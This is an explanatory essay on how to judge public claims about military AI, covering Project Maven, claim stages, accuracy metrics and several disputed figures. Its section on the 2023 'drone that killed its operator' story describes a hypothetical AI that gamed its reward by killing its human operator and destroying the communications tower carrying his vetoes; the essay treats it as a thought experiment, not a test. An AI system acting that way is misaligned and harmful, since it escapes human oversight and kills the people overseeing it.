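# How Reliable Are Public Accounts of Military AI?

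## Military AI systems and the people who describe them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as searching drone video for vehicles, proposing targets or steering a weapon in its last seconds of flight. Most of what the public knows about it comes from officials, the companies that sell it, contract notices, leaks, wreckage, and the reporters who piece these together. Few of the people who describe these systems can test them. So little information gets out that even a specialist can be unsure how the military is using AI. Jon Bateman, who studies AI for a living and once worked as a civilian adviser in the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, said he was not sure how the US military was using it in the war with Iran. He was speaking during that war, in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's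 AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

A capability claim is a public statement that a military system exists, is in use, or can do something to a stated standard. To judge one, readers need to know something about both the system and the person describing it.

### Three families of system

Computer vision is software that labels objects in images. To teach a program to recognize trucks, for example, developers give it many pictures in which people have marked the trucks, and adjust it until it can mark them in new pictures. An analyst watching drone video then sees a box around a shape. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter whom Bateman was interviewing, describes a demonstration that used a James Bond chase, in which the words "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket" appear as each object comes into view. The software outputs only a label and a position, so the label "truck" doesn't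 show whose truck it is.

A decision-support system gathers data and suggests targets or actions to the people who make the decisions. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they used hand-built decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military software by philosophers and engineers, explains that many newer systems learn patterns from data. One of its examples is Gospel, an Israeli system that uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel says that a human must approve every strike.

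An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, an old and fairly simple example, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. It attacks air-defence radars, and the person who launches it chooses the area but not the particular radar. Other weapons have a narrower autonomous function. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module meant to guide a drone to its target when jamming cuts the pilot's link. Outsiders can rarely tell from a strike which kind of weapon carried it out.

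### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the version shown in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. A drone or satellite films the ground. Computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target, and a person can confirm or correct the label. The user selects the target, and the software compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects on video.

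Computer vision is used at the start of this chain, and again at the end if analysts use it to look for damage. Decision-support systems are used in the middle, where someone chooses a target and matches a weapon to it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks the target itself, so the last human decision comes earlier, at launch.

Much of the gain in speed comes from joining the steps together. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine separate systems. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time just collecting data. A claim that AI made targeting ten times faster may therefore be mostly about connecting systems, and it could be true even if the software recognises a tank no better than before.

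### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, to apply AI to intelligence and targeting. One of its products is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir that brings Maven's detections and other data into one targeting interface. The programme also includes work outside the platform, notably the computer-vision models that recognise targets. The platform, in turn, uses more than computer vision. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024, and large language models (programs that read and write text) now help its users ask questions about documents. People call both the programme and the platform "Maven", which causes confusion even about money. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, attributes a contract ceiling of more than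 $1 billion to the platform. CSIS attributes it to the programme and says that platform work was added to that contract in autumn 2025.

The programme began because US drones were filming more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner and withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Cukor wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot to get its coordinates for a strike, and he took the idea to Palantir. Manson dates the platform's first real operational use to 2022, when US staff in Europe used it to look for Russian forces and passed their locations to Ukraine. The models performed poorly at first with snow and tanks, and the team had them retrained overnight. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports a five-year contract, awarded in May 2024, to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands,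 the headquarters that run US operations. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make the platform a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would make it a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget.

By late 2026, "uses Maven" could describe many kinds of work. At the conference Harper covered, a Pentagon official said the platform had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September. But Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that it now serves logistics, readiness and budgeting as well. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October and has moved its routine situation reports onto it. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, counts some 5,500 Marines who used it in a single month, some of whom may never have used it for targeting.

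### Who can see what

Every public account rests partly on what its author could observe and partly on what the author took from others. Different kinds of sources can directly observe very different things.

- Official statements come from people who see orders, internal reports, user numbers and strike totals. They seldom watch the software at work, and they choose what to release. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that Pentagon spokespersons would not even confirm who directs the Maven Smart System.
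- Vendor material comes from people who know the design, the training data and the company's own trials. They may know little of what a customer does with the product on a secret network. Their numbers can also be true and unhelpful. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames; Wood and colleagues work out that this is less than ten hours of film.
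- Budgets and contracts record what a government asked for, or agreed to pay for. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a companion platform. That is good evidence of intent and no evidence of performance.
- Test reports come from people who watched a system under known conditions. The best-known figure for the Maven Smart System comes from an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. It is a striking result, and it describes an exercise.
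- Leaks and insider testimony come from people who saw their own corner of an organisation. Public knowledge of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores individuals as possible targets, rests mainly on reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Analysts can describe how their unit treated a score. They may not know how engineers computed it.
- Open-source investigation is inquiry from publicly available material such as images, wreckage, records and local testimony. Investigators see physical traces. Manson tells of a jet ski that washed up in Turkey, to the alarm of some in the Pentagon, who had a secret programme to turn jet skis into armed autonomous boats. A hull on a beach is strong evidence that a craft exists. It is weaker evidence about how the craft steered itself.
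- Press reports come from people who talk to all the others. Reporters observe speakers and documents, rarely the system, and their advantage is that they can set one source against another. They do not always use it: Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

Most published accounts combine several of these. The CSIS explainer draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, Manson's book, budget papers and a report by Congress's auditors. It is the clearest public description of the platform, but nearly everything in it about what the platform does comes from the maker, the customer or people who worked on the project. At one point CSIS argues that because users can check the software's labels, the platform can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour. That conclusion also depends on how well analysts check the labels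 when the military is striking a thousand targets a day, and CSIS cites no measurement of this.

### From a test to a headline

Qualifications also get lost as a claim passes from one speaker to the next. In a hypothetical case, two army units are testing software that finds vehicles in drone video, and an analyst confirms each detection before anyone acts on it.

| Speaker | Words | What has dropped out |
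|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | "In clear daytime video from one desert range, the detector boxed 184 of 200 parked trucks. We have not tried it at night or in towns." | Nothing yet |
| Programme manager, on a slide | "92% of vehicles detected in field test" | The daylight, the desert, and the fact that these were trucks standing still |
| Vendor, in a press release | "Identifies military vehicles with 92% accuracy" | The difference between finding a vehicle and establishing whose it is |
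| Official, at a conference | "Our AI finds enemy targets with over 90% accuracy, and our troops have it today" | The trial; the word "vehicle" |
| Headline | "Army AI picks targets with 90% accuracy" | The analyst |

Each speaker reworded the line above for a new audience, and may not have lied in doing so. The number barely changed, but the speakers dropped everything that gave it meaning, so the headline appears to report an authoritative measurement that nobody made.

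Real accounts of the Iran war differ in a similar way, though over a single verb. Harper reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. CSIS also says the platform helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Terrill writes that officials say they used Maven to "identify and bomb" more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Software can help with a strike by passing along coordinates that analysts chose months earlier. Identifying a target means finding it, or at least establishing what it is, so saying that Maven was used to identify targets is a much bigger claim about the software. These statements cover different periods, so none is simply a copy of another, and a reader cannot tell whether the officials or the reporter chose the stronger verb.

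### Why "AI" is too broad a word

The word "AI" makes a claim vague even if no one drops its qualifications. It covers face recognition, missile guidance, forecasts of when an aircraft engine will need repair, and chatbots that search regulations. Wood and colleagues argue that what is true of one of these is often not true of another, so praise or criticism of "military AI" in general doesn't refer to anything definite. They accept that lawmakers may need an umbrella term to set the scope of a rule, but they object to using it when discussing a particular system.

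Manson reports that Maven's engineers took models built to find things like tanks in satellite images and adapted them to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. The models sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort fell short because the software was hard to fit to many types of drone and the algorithms kept arriving late. The claim that "Maven's AI works" could therefore be right about software on an analyst's screen and wrong about software on a drone at sea. Manson also reports that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the Iran campaign, where it sped up the work around decisions but did not pick out targets in images. A reader told only that the strikes involved "AI" could not distinguish Claude's role from that of the computer vision.

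Wood and colleagues offer a template for more definite descriptions, in which the writer names the type of software, what it can do, the step of the work at which people use it, and how they control it. "The army uses AI for targeting" then becomes, for instance, "computer vision marks possible vehicles in drone video, and an analyst accepts or rejects each mark before anyone proposes a strike". An inspector, a leaked manual or a former analyst could contradict that sentence. Because of secrecy, an outsider often cannot fill in all four parts, and Wood and colleagues admit to some educated guesswork themselves. A blank is still useful because it shows which information is missing from the public account.

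Official vocabulary in the United States has recently become even vaguer. Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Trump calls the new term more accurate. Developers usually use it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The Pentagon office that runs the Maven Smart System is now called the Super Intelligence Office, but the software analysts use has not changed since August. Vincent reports that Stanley, in announcing the new name, promised that the office's existing programmes would continue uninterrupted.

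## What stage a claim refers to

Readers can have an exact description of a system without knowing how far its development or use has progressed. "Computer vision marks possible vehicles in drone video" could describe a proposal on a slide, a system being tested in a trial or one being used in a war. Most public claims about military AI refer to one of seven stages.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that would establish it |
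|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has described the system or announced a plan for it | The speech, paper or plan |
| Requested | A buyer has asked for it, for instance in a request for proposal, a notice that describes what the buyer wants and invites bids | The notice or the budget line |
| Demonstrated | The maker or owner has shown it working, in conditions of their own choosing | A recording or a witness, with an account of what people did off camera |
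| Tested | Someone has measured it against a standard fixed beforehand and kept a record of the failures | A report that gives the conditions, the number of trials and the results |
| Fielded | Ordinary units have it, along with people trained to use it | Delivery records, photographs from units, counts of active users |
| Used in combat | A unit has used it in a real operation | Wreckage, logs or first-hand testimony tied to a particular operation |
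| Shown to be effective | It has brought a better result than the same forces would have had without it | A comparison with a stated measure and a stated baseline |

Some systems move through these stages in order. TITAN is a truck-mounted ground station meant to use AI to help with targeting. Palantir won a $178 million contract in March 2024 to supply ten of them, according to GZERO Media's *Palantir delivers two key AI systems to the US Army*. *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army ordered production in September 2026 and expects eight more vehicles over 18 months. The claim "the Army has TITAN" became true when the first truck arrived, so it doesn't show how many soldiers have access to the system.

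Other systems don't go through the stages in order. US staff used the Maven Smart System to find Russian forces in 2022, before the exercises that produced its best-known result and four years before the Pentagon ordered officials to make it a formal programme. Combat use therefore doesn't prove that anyone tested a system first, and it doesn't prove that the system helped either.

Many misleading accounts are accurate about one stage, but readers take them to describe a later one. The word "can" causes much of this confusion because it covers both a single successful test on a range and routine performance in war.

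### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that about 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps refined the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers progressed from simple simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one exercise. It found that the corps "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq.

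That puts the claim somewhere between demonstrated and tested. Probasco gives no footnote for it and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of targets that were correct. In fairness, the study is about how the army and its contractors built the software, not the details of how soldiers use it.

The baseline is uncertain too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* describes a team in the 2003 war that hunted Scud missiles and other high-priority mobile targets. If this is the cell in question, it was searching for launchers the enemy was trying to hide, which is harder than finding practice targets. It is also unclear who is included in the two staff numbers. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, who may include people who supported the cell from elsewhere. The 20 may leave out similar helpers,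 such as the software developers who worked alongside the soldiers.

Later accounts kept both numbers but changed the verb. CSET's summary of the study, on its page for the *MWI Podcast* (2024), describes the corps as targeting as well as the best unit in recent history "with two thousand fewer servicemembers", which suggests that the corps had once employed them. Palantir's executives then repeated the comparison to investors on an earnings call for the third quarter of 2024. They spoke of one corps, but The Stack headlined its article on the call *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*, which extended the saving to the whole department.

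The claim became stronger again in May 2025, when Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth told an industry audience that the corps had managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 performance. Whitworth was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and runs Maven's computer-vision work. The agency published his speech as *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. His only support for "exceed" was the same pair of staff numbers, so he was probably repeating the old result rather than reporting a new one.

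By March 2026, the claim was being repeated without mention of the exercise. At a Palantir conference that month, Chad Wahlquist, an architect at the company, described what "normally" took 2,000 intelligence officers, according to a Register report quoted in the essay *Integrated AI*. But 2,000 was the staff of one cell in one invasion, and nothing in Probasco's account suggests that it was normal. *Pentagon AI Speeds Warfare in Iran Strikes, Raising Questions of Accountability* (2026), a Daily Perspective article written by an AI persona, then credited Wahlquist with the claim that Maven "has allowed the Pentagon to reduce" the officers it needs for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20.

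A real staff reduction would leave traces, such as abolished posts or officers moved to other work, and none of these accounts mentions any. The exercise result may well be sound, in which case it is good evidence that a small cell could do this work under practice conditions. But the Pentagon has not yet shown that it works this way in war.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets in Iran "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before Maven. The comparison makes it easy to confuse three quantities: how many targets US forces struck, how many the software suggested, and how many US forces could have struck without it.

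The number of targets struck is the best-supported figure. It is consistent with the total of 13,000 in 38 days, which Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces to a White House count from April 2026. That total averages about 340 a day, so the first day was exceptional. Terrill attributes to officials a figure of more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, which also suggests that the pace fell after day one, to roughly a third of the first day's. This is probably because planners enter a war with targets already prepared. The first day's total would then depend heavily on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. The totals also depend on how targets are counted. An airfield might count once or twenty times, and no counting rule is published with them.

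Nobody has published how many targets AI suggested. Klare reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons, but they gave no figure. *Palantir Maven + Anthropic Claude AI System Processes Classified Data* (2026), a machine-written article from gentic.news, nevertheless states that the software generated about 1,000 "target packages" in 24 hours. It presents a count of strikes as a count of suggestions. The true number of suggestions could be far higher than 1,000 if officers rejected most of them, or far lower if most of the day's targets came from older lists. Outsiders would learn more from the share of suggestions that officers rejected than from either total.

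"Tenfold" implies that US forces could previously strike about 100 targets a day, but CSIS cites no source for this baseline and names no earlier campaign. The 38-day average would be about three and a half times that baseline. The explainer later cites an anonymous NGA official in Katrina Manson's book on Maven, who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. It is impossible to tell whether the first "tenfold" came from this claim. The official's figure measures the speed of targeting rather than the number of targets struck, and analysts might process each target ten times faster without any increase in the number of bombers.

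Maven's speed claims have the same weakness. Whitworth reported that during one exercise, one unit's targeting cell cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from "hours to minutes". At the March 2026 conference, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, showed the software directing a machine gun on an armoured vehicle. According to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), he said that the process used to take hours and that the Pentagon had reduced the time "significantly", but he gave no number. The Daily Perspective put "months to minutes" above its article on that conference but did not explain the months in the article. Even the number of older systems that Maven replaced is a speaker's estimate. Stanley put it at eight or nine in March, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September the AI chief's figure was "six, eight,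 ten". A usable speed claim would give the typical time per target, with and without the platform, over a known number of comparable engagements.

A second figure of 1,000 adds to the confusion. Probasco wrote in 2024 that army leaders hoped units would one day make 1,000 decisions an hour with Maven, including decisions to leave a target alone. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* refers to targets instead of decisions in its headline, though the article calls the figure an "ultimate goal". The Iran figure works out at about 42 strikes an hour for the entire US force, but it can't be compared with the army's goal because it counts strikes rather than decisions.

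Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a claim about the last stage. In an interview excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he predicted that people would remember the campaign as the first large one that AI made "substantially more productive". Target totals cannot establish this because they measure how much US forces struck, not whether each strike hit the right target or weakened Iran. The White House maintained that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, while the *New York Times* and other outlets documented wrecked civilian facilities. To show that Maven made the campaign more effective, the Pentagon would need to compare the campaign's results, including errors, with those of a similar operation run without Maven.

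### Eighty thousand users

User numbers belong to the fielded stage, and an estimate of them can be about right even when its inputs are weak. For example, CSIS estimated, without a direct count, that the Maven Smart System had roughly 80,000 users. CSIS started from a reported figure of 20,000 users in May 2025 and applied Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months, which gives 80,000 after a year.

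The 20,000 were probably users of a different tool. Whitworth said in the May 2025 speech that "NGA Maven" had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 tools. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), a report on the speech, explains that NGA Maven is a tool for analysing imagery, distinct from the Maven Smart System. Other coverage merged the two. Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, for example, put Whitworth's figure next to a sentence on the rapid spread of the Maven Smart System. The two groups surely overlap, but no one has said by how much.

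The growth rate comes from a company that gains when customers and investors believe its product is spreading, but it roughly matches the official counts Harper reported from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. If the number of users had doubled every six months from 20,000 in May 2025, it would have reached about 50,000 in January 2026, almost exactly Mazol's number, and about 127,000 in September, when he counted more than 100,000. If growth between Mazol's two dates was steady, the platform had about 70,000 users in May 2026. The estimate of 80,000 was therefore reasonable, though some of the agreement may be luck.

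A "user" could be someone with an account, someone who logged in this month or someone who picks targets every day, and Mazol did not say which. "Available" is even weaker evidence of use, since a contract or an order can give platform access to thousands of people who never log in.

Mazol also treated the growth as a sign of quality, saying that people want Maven "once they see the power of it". Some surely do, but others may have joined because their command moved its routine reports onto the platform. A hundred thousand users show that the Pentagon has fielded Maven widely, but they are weak evidence that it improves targeting.

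### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. He said its trainers rewarded it for destroying air-defence missiles, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. The drone lost points when the operator refused permission, so it killed the operator. When the trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

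The society published a summary, and within days news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had attacked its operator in an Air Force simulation. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military that nobody had run.

A thought experiment had been mistaken for a test. The idea behind it is reasonable, since programs that learn by maximising a score sometimes raise it in ways their designers never intended. For the story to happen in a simulator, though, the simulator would have to let the drone attack its own operator, and the program would have to learn that doing so raised its score. A thought experiment assumes the program would learn this, and only a test could show whether it does. The society's summary named no simulator and gave no date or number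 of runs, all of which a real test would have had.

The Air Force had an obvious motive to deny the story, and Hamilton's correction suited his employer, so the denial and the correction do not prove that no such simulation took place. But Hamilton's talk was the only public evidence of one, and he withdrew the claim. The story is still useful as a warning about how designers reward learning systems, but it is not evidence of what the Air Force had built.

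### The Beijing parade

China's military parade of September 2025 prominently featured uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* calls these aircraft "autonomous". Spectators could not have seen whether they were, because autonomy depends on software and a parade shows only the outside of a machine.

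A parade is also a weak kind of demonstration. When Stanley showed Maven to an audience, people at least saw the software perform a task, though one its owner had chosen. The vehicles in Beijing only had to pass by, so each could have been a production model, a prototype or a mock-up. The display is good evidence that China wants others to believe it has such weapons, and fair evidence that it is working on them. Evidence that it has fielded them would be something like several aircraft of one type at an ordinary air base, or crews training with them month after month.

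Combat use is further off still. The Decoder, summarising an article by three CSET researchers, notes that the war in Ukraine has shown a wide gap between developing autonomous drones and using them well on a contested battlefield. The Chinese army has little combat experience. It also lacks much of the data needed to train such software, including classified images of military equipment and recordings of different radars' signals. The researchers studied thousands of the army's procurement requests, and The Decoder goes from describing those requests to saying that the army "is testing" AI for uncrewed combat vehicles and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space. A request alone would show only that the army wanted these things.

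## What accuracy figures show

When someone does test a military AI system, the public usually sees the result as a single percentage called "accuracy." Engineers use that word for one measure, which is often the least informative one when targets are rare. Officials and reporters also use it for several other measures, and the same software can score 95 percent on one and 15 percent on another.

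### Four measures of one detector

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, and 1 in 100 is a target. It detects 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of real targets that the system detects: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
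- The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent.
- Precision is the share of its detections that are correct: 90 of 585, or about 15 percent.
- Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of all its judgements that are correct, including the decisions not to flag something: 9,495 of 10,000, or about 95 percent.

A company could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy for this detector, even though about 85 percent of its detections are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate, because it would be right about all 9,900 objects that are not targets.

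Precision is low here because of the base rate, which is the share of objects that are targets. Other objects outnumber targets 99 to 1, so mistakes on 5 percent of them swamp the 90 correct detections. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

On a test range where half the objects are targets, the same detector would have a precision of about 95 percent. Over a city where 1 vehicle in 1,000 is a target, its precision would be below 2 percent. To reach 90 percent precision at the original base rate of 1 in 100, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent without reducing recall.

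Developers can also trade one measure for another. A detector gives each possible target a confidence score, and someone sets the minimum score for a box to appear on the screen. Lowering that minimum finds more of the real targets but produces more false alarms. In the hypothetical desert trial, the engineer reported that the software boxed 184 of 200 trucks, which is a recall of 92 percent. A detector that also boxed every shed and boulder on the range could have had the same recall.

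### What counts as correct

A score also depends on what the testers count. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Maven's early software examined each frame of drone video separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off. Analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. If such software boxes a truck in 8 frames out of 10, a tester who counts frames will record a recall of 80 percent, while one who counts trucks will record 100 percent.

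Testers must also decide how exact a label has to be. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the algorithms could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Labeling a wreck "tank" might count as a success in a recognition test, but it fails an analyst who needs to know whether the tank can still fight. Inflatable decoys cause a similar problem. The standard may be much looser at sea. Manson told Bateman of an argument that once civilian ships had left an area, software might be good enough if it could detect that something was there, even if it could not identify which ship it was. Accuracy measured by that standard would probably be far higher than accuracy in naming the type of ship.

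Accuracy figures also depend on the choice of test images. A trial that used only uncovered, parked vehicles would not show how camouflage affects targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. He expected it to do better in a massive offensive, when vehicles are in the open. This is a practitioner's estimate rather than a test result, but his company makes semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate the technology's performance.

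Weather can also change a score. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco that an algorithm performed worse as the weather shifted, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. According to Manson, if a drone boat has only one camera, sea spray on the lens can make the software lose track of a ship.

### Maven's 60 percent

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, gives the most exact account of them. Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in falling snow. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time.

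Other writers describe the same figures differently. Air Force Times applies the 60 percent to "objects" in general and calls it Maven's accuracy "overall", with a drop below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The 60 percent could be an average over all conditions, in which case Maven does better on a clear day, or it could be the clear-day score, in which case the average is lower. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) applies the figure of under 30 percent to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where it notes that the weather can change the landscape abruptly. But *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, so one would expect it to do relatively well there.

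None of these four accounts names who ran the test or gives its date or the number of images. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data. The DeepLearning.AI summary describes the people in the comparison as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that refined the Maven Smart System in its exercises. Manson, who covers the subject for Bloomberg, visited the corps in about 2023 and saw a demonstration before she wrote a magazine article on the platform. The figures therefore most likely came from the corps itself, and the test most likely took place in 2023 or shortly before. Because the corps had strong reasons to want Maven to look good, an unflattering figure is more believable.

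Even in Toh and Ayoub's version, the comparison is incomplete. "Correctly identified a tank" sounds like recall, and nobody has published the matching number of false alarms. It is unclear whether the soldiers saw the same images as the software, or how long they had to look at them. There is no figure for soldiers in snow, so comparing the software's 30 percent in snow with the soldiers' 84 percent would be unfair to the software. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. The 84 percent is therefore a rare human baseline, and it would be useful to know how the corps obtained it.

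Accounts of other deployments give a wider range of accuracy scores. The earliest public score is in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, and The Wire China's interview with Manson give several more.

| Where and when | Figure | What it measures | Account |
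|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, late 2017 | About 60%, then about 80% after just over a week | People, cars and types of building identified correctly in drone video | Government Executive |
| Somalia, early deployment | Under 50% | Detections that were correct, which is precision | Kraus |
| Philippines, before the war in Ukraine | 30% or lower | "Accuracy", undefined | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | 10 to 30% before retraining | "Detection scores", undefined | The Wire China |
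| Published in 2024 | About 60%, or 30% in snow | Tanks identified correctly | Toh and Ayoub |

Maven's 2017 and 2024 figures in this table aren't comparable, because the objects, the cameras and probably the measures were different, so the lower 2024 figure doesn't show that Maven got worse. The 2017 figure also came after the team had updated the software six times in about eight days while it was working in one place. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that the place had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, as well as unfamiliar animals. The rise to 80 percent shows how quickly developers could adapt the software to one location, but not how well it would work in the next. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, software that had become good enough in the desert could hardly recognise anything.

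The two earliest accounts seem to conflict. Government Executive, relying heavily on Shanahan, called the first deployment an early win. Kraus reports from Manson's book that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. The accounts may describe different places, but both could be right even about the same software. If it correctly labelled 80 of 100 real vehicles and also drew 100 boxes around bushes and shadows, its recall would be 80 percent and its precision 44 percent. A general could honestly report that it found 80 percent of vehicles, even though more than half the boxes on an analyst's screen were wrong.

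The 2024 score is still the latest for the whole system. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be" for the models that the Pentagon began training in 2023 to recognise Chinese warships, but she gave no percentage. Developers have had more than two years to retrain the tank-finding models since Bloomberg's report, and computer vision has improved in that time. Air Force Times presented the old measurement as if it were current when it wrote in March 2026 that Maven "can" identify objects at roughly 60 percent accuracy. The current figure could well be much higher, at least in places where the Pentagon has plenty of recent images.

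### Confidence and accuracy

A program's confidence can differ from its accuracy. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, the program did well when a sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its developers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time.

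The 25 percent comes from comparing the program's answers with the truth. The 90 percent comes from the program's own confidence scores, which often appear next to a box on a screen. Engineers call these scores well calibrated if they match how often the program is right, so that about 90 percent of detections scored at 90 percent are correct. Scores that are well calibrated on one kind of image may not be on another. A demonstration that shows a vehicle labeled "tank, 94%" is therefore no evidence that the program is right 94 percent of the time.

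Simpson blamed the training data. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians, so researchers often add artificial ones. His account is a rough recollection of one experiment, and because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, it is impossible to tell which lowered the accuracy. The program was experimental and is now five years old, so the 25 percent figure doesn't show how accurate the Air Force's current systems are. Air Force Times repeated the figure in 2026 as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with a second sensor.

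### India's 94 percent

India's army has published a much more flattering number. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni ran the army's information systems during Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025. He later told reporters that the army had fed 26 years of historical data into AI. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* quotes him as saying that with this modelling and live data, "94 percent accuracy was achieved". He said this let the army pinpoint where a gun or a missile unit "would be located on the border".

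Sahni was in a position to know what the army had measured, and the quotation is first-hand. But he seems to have been describing a forecast of where Pakistani equipment would be, which is a different task from recognising a tank in a photograph. A forecast needs a margin of error, because a location accurate to within 50 metres is enough to aim artillery, while one accurate to within five kilometres is only enough to decide where to send a drone. The army would also have needed an independent way to check its predictions across the border, such as later drone images, and ThePrint's report mentions none. The report also doesn't give the number of predictions or the number of Pakistani units that the model failed to predict.

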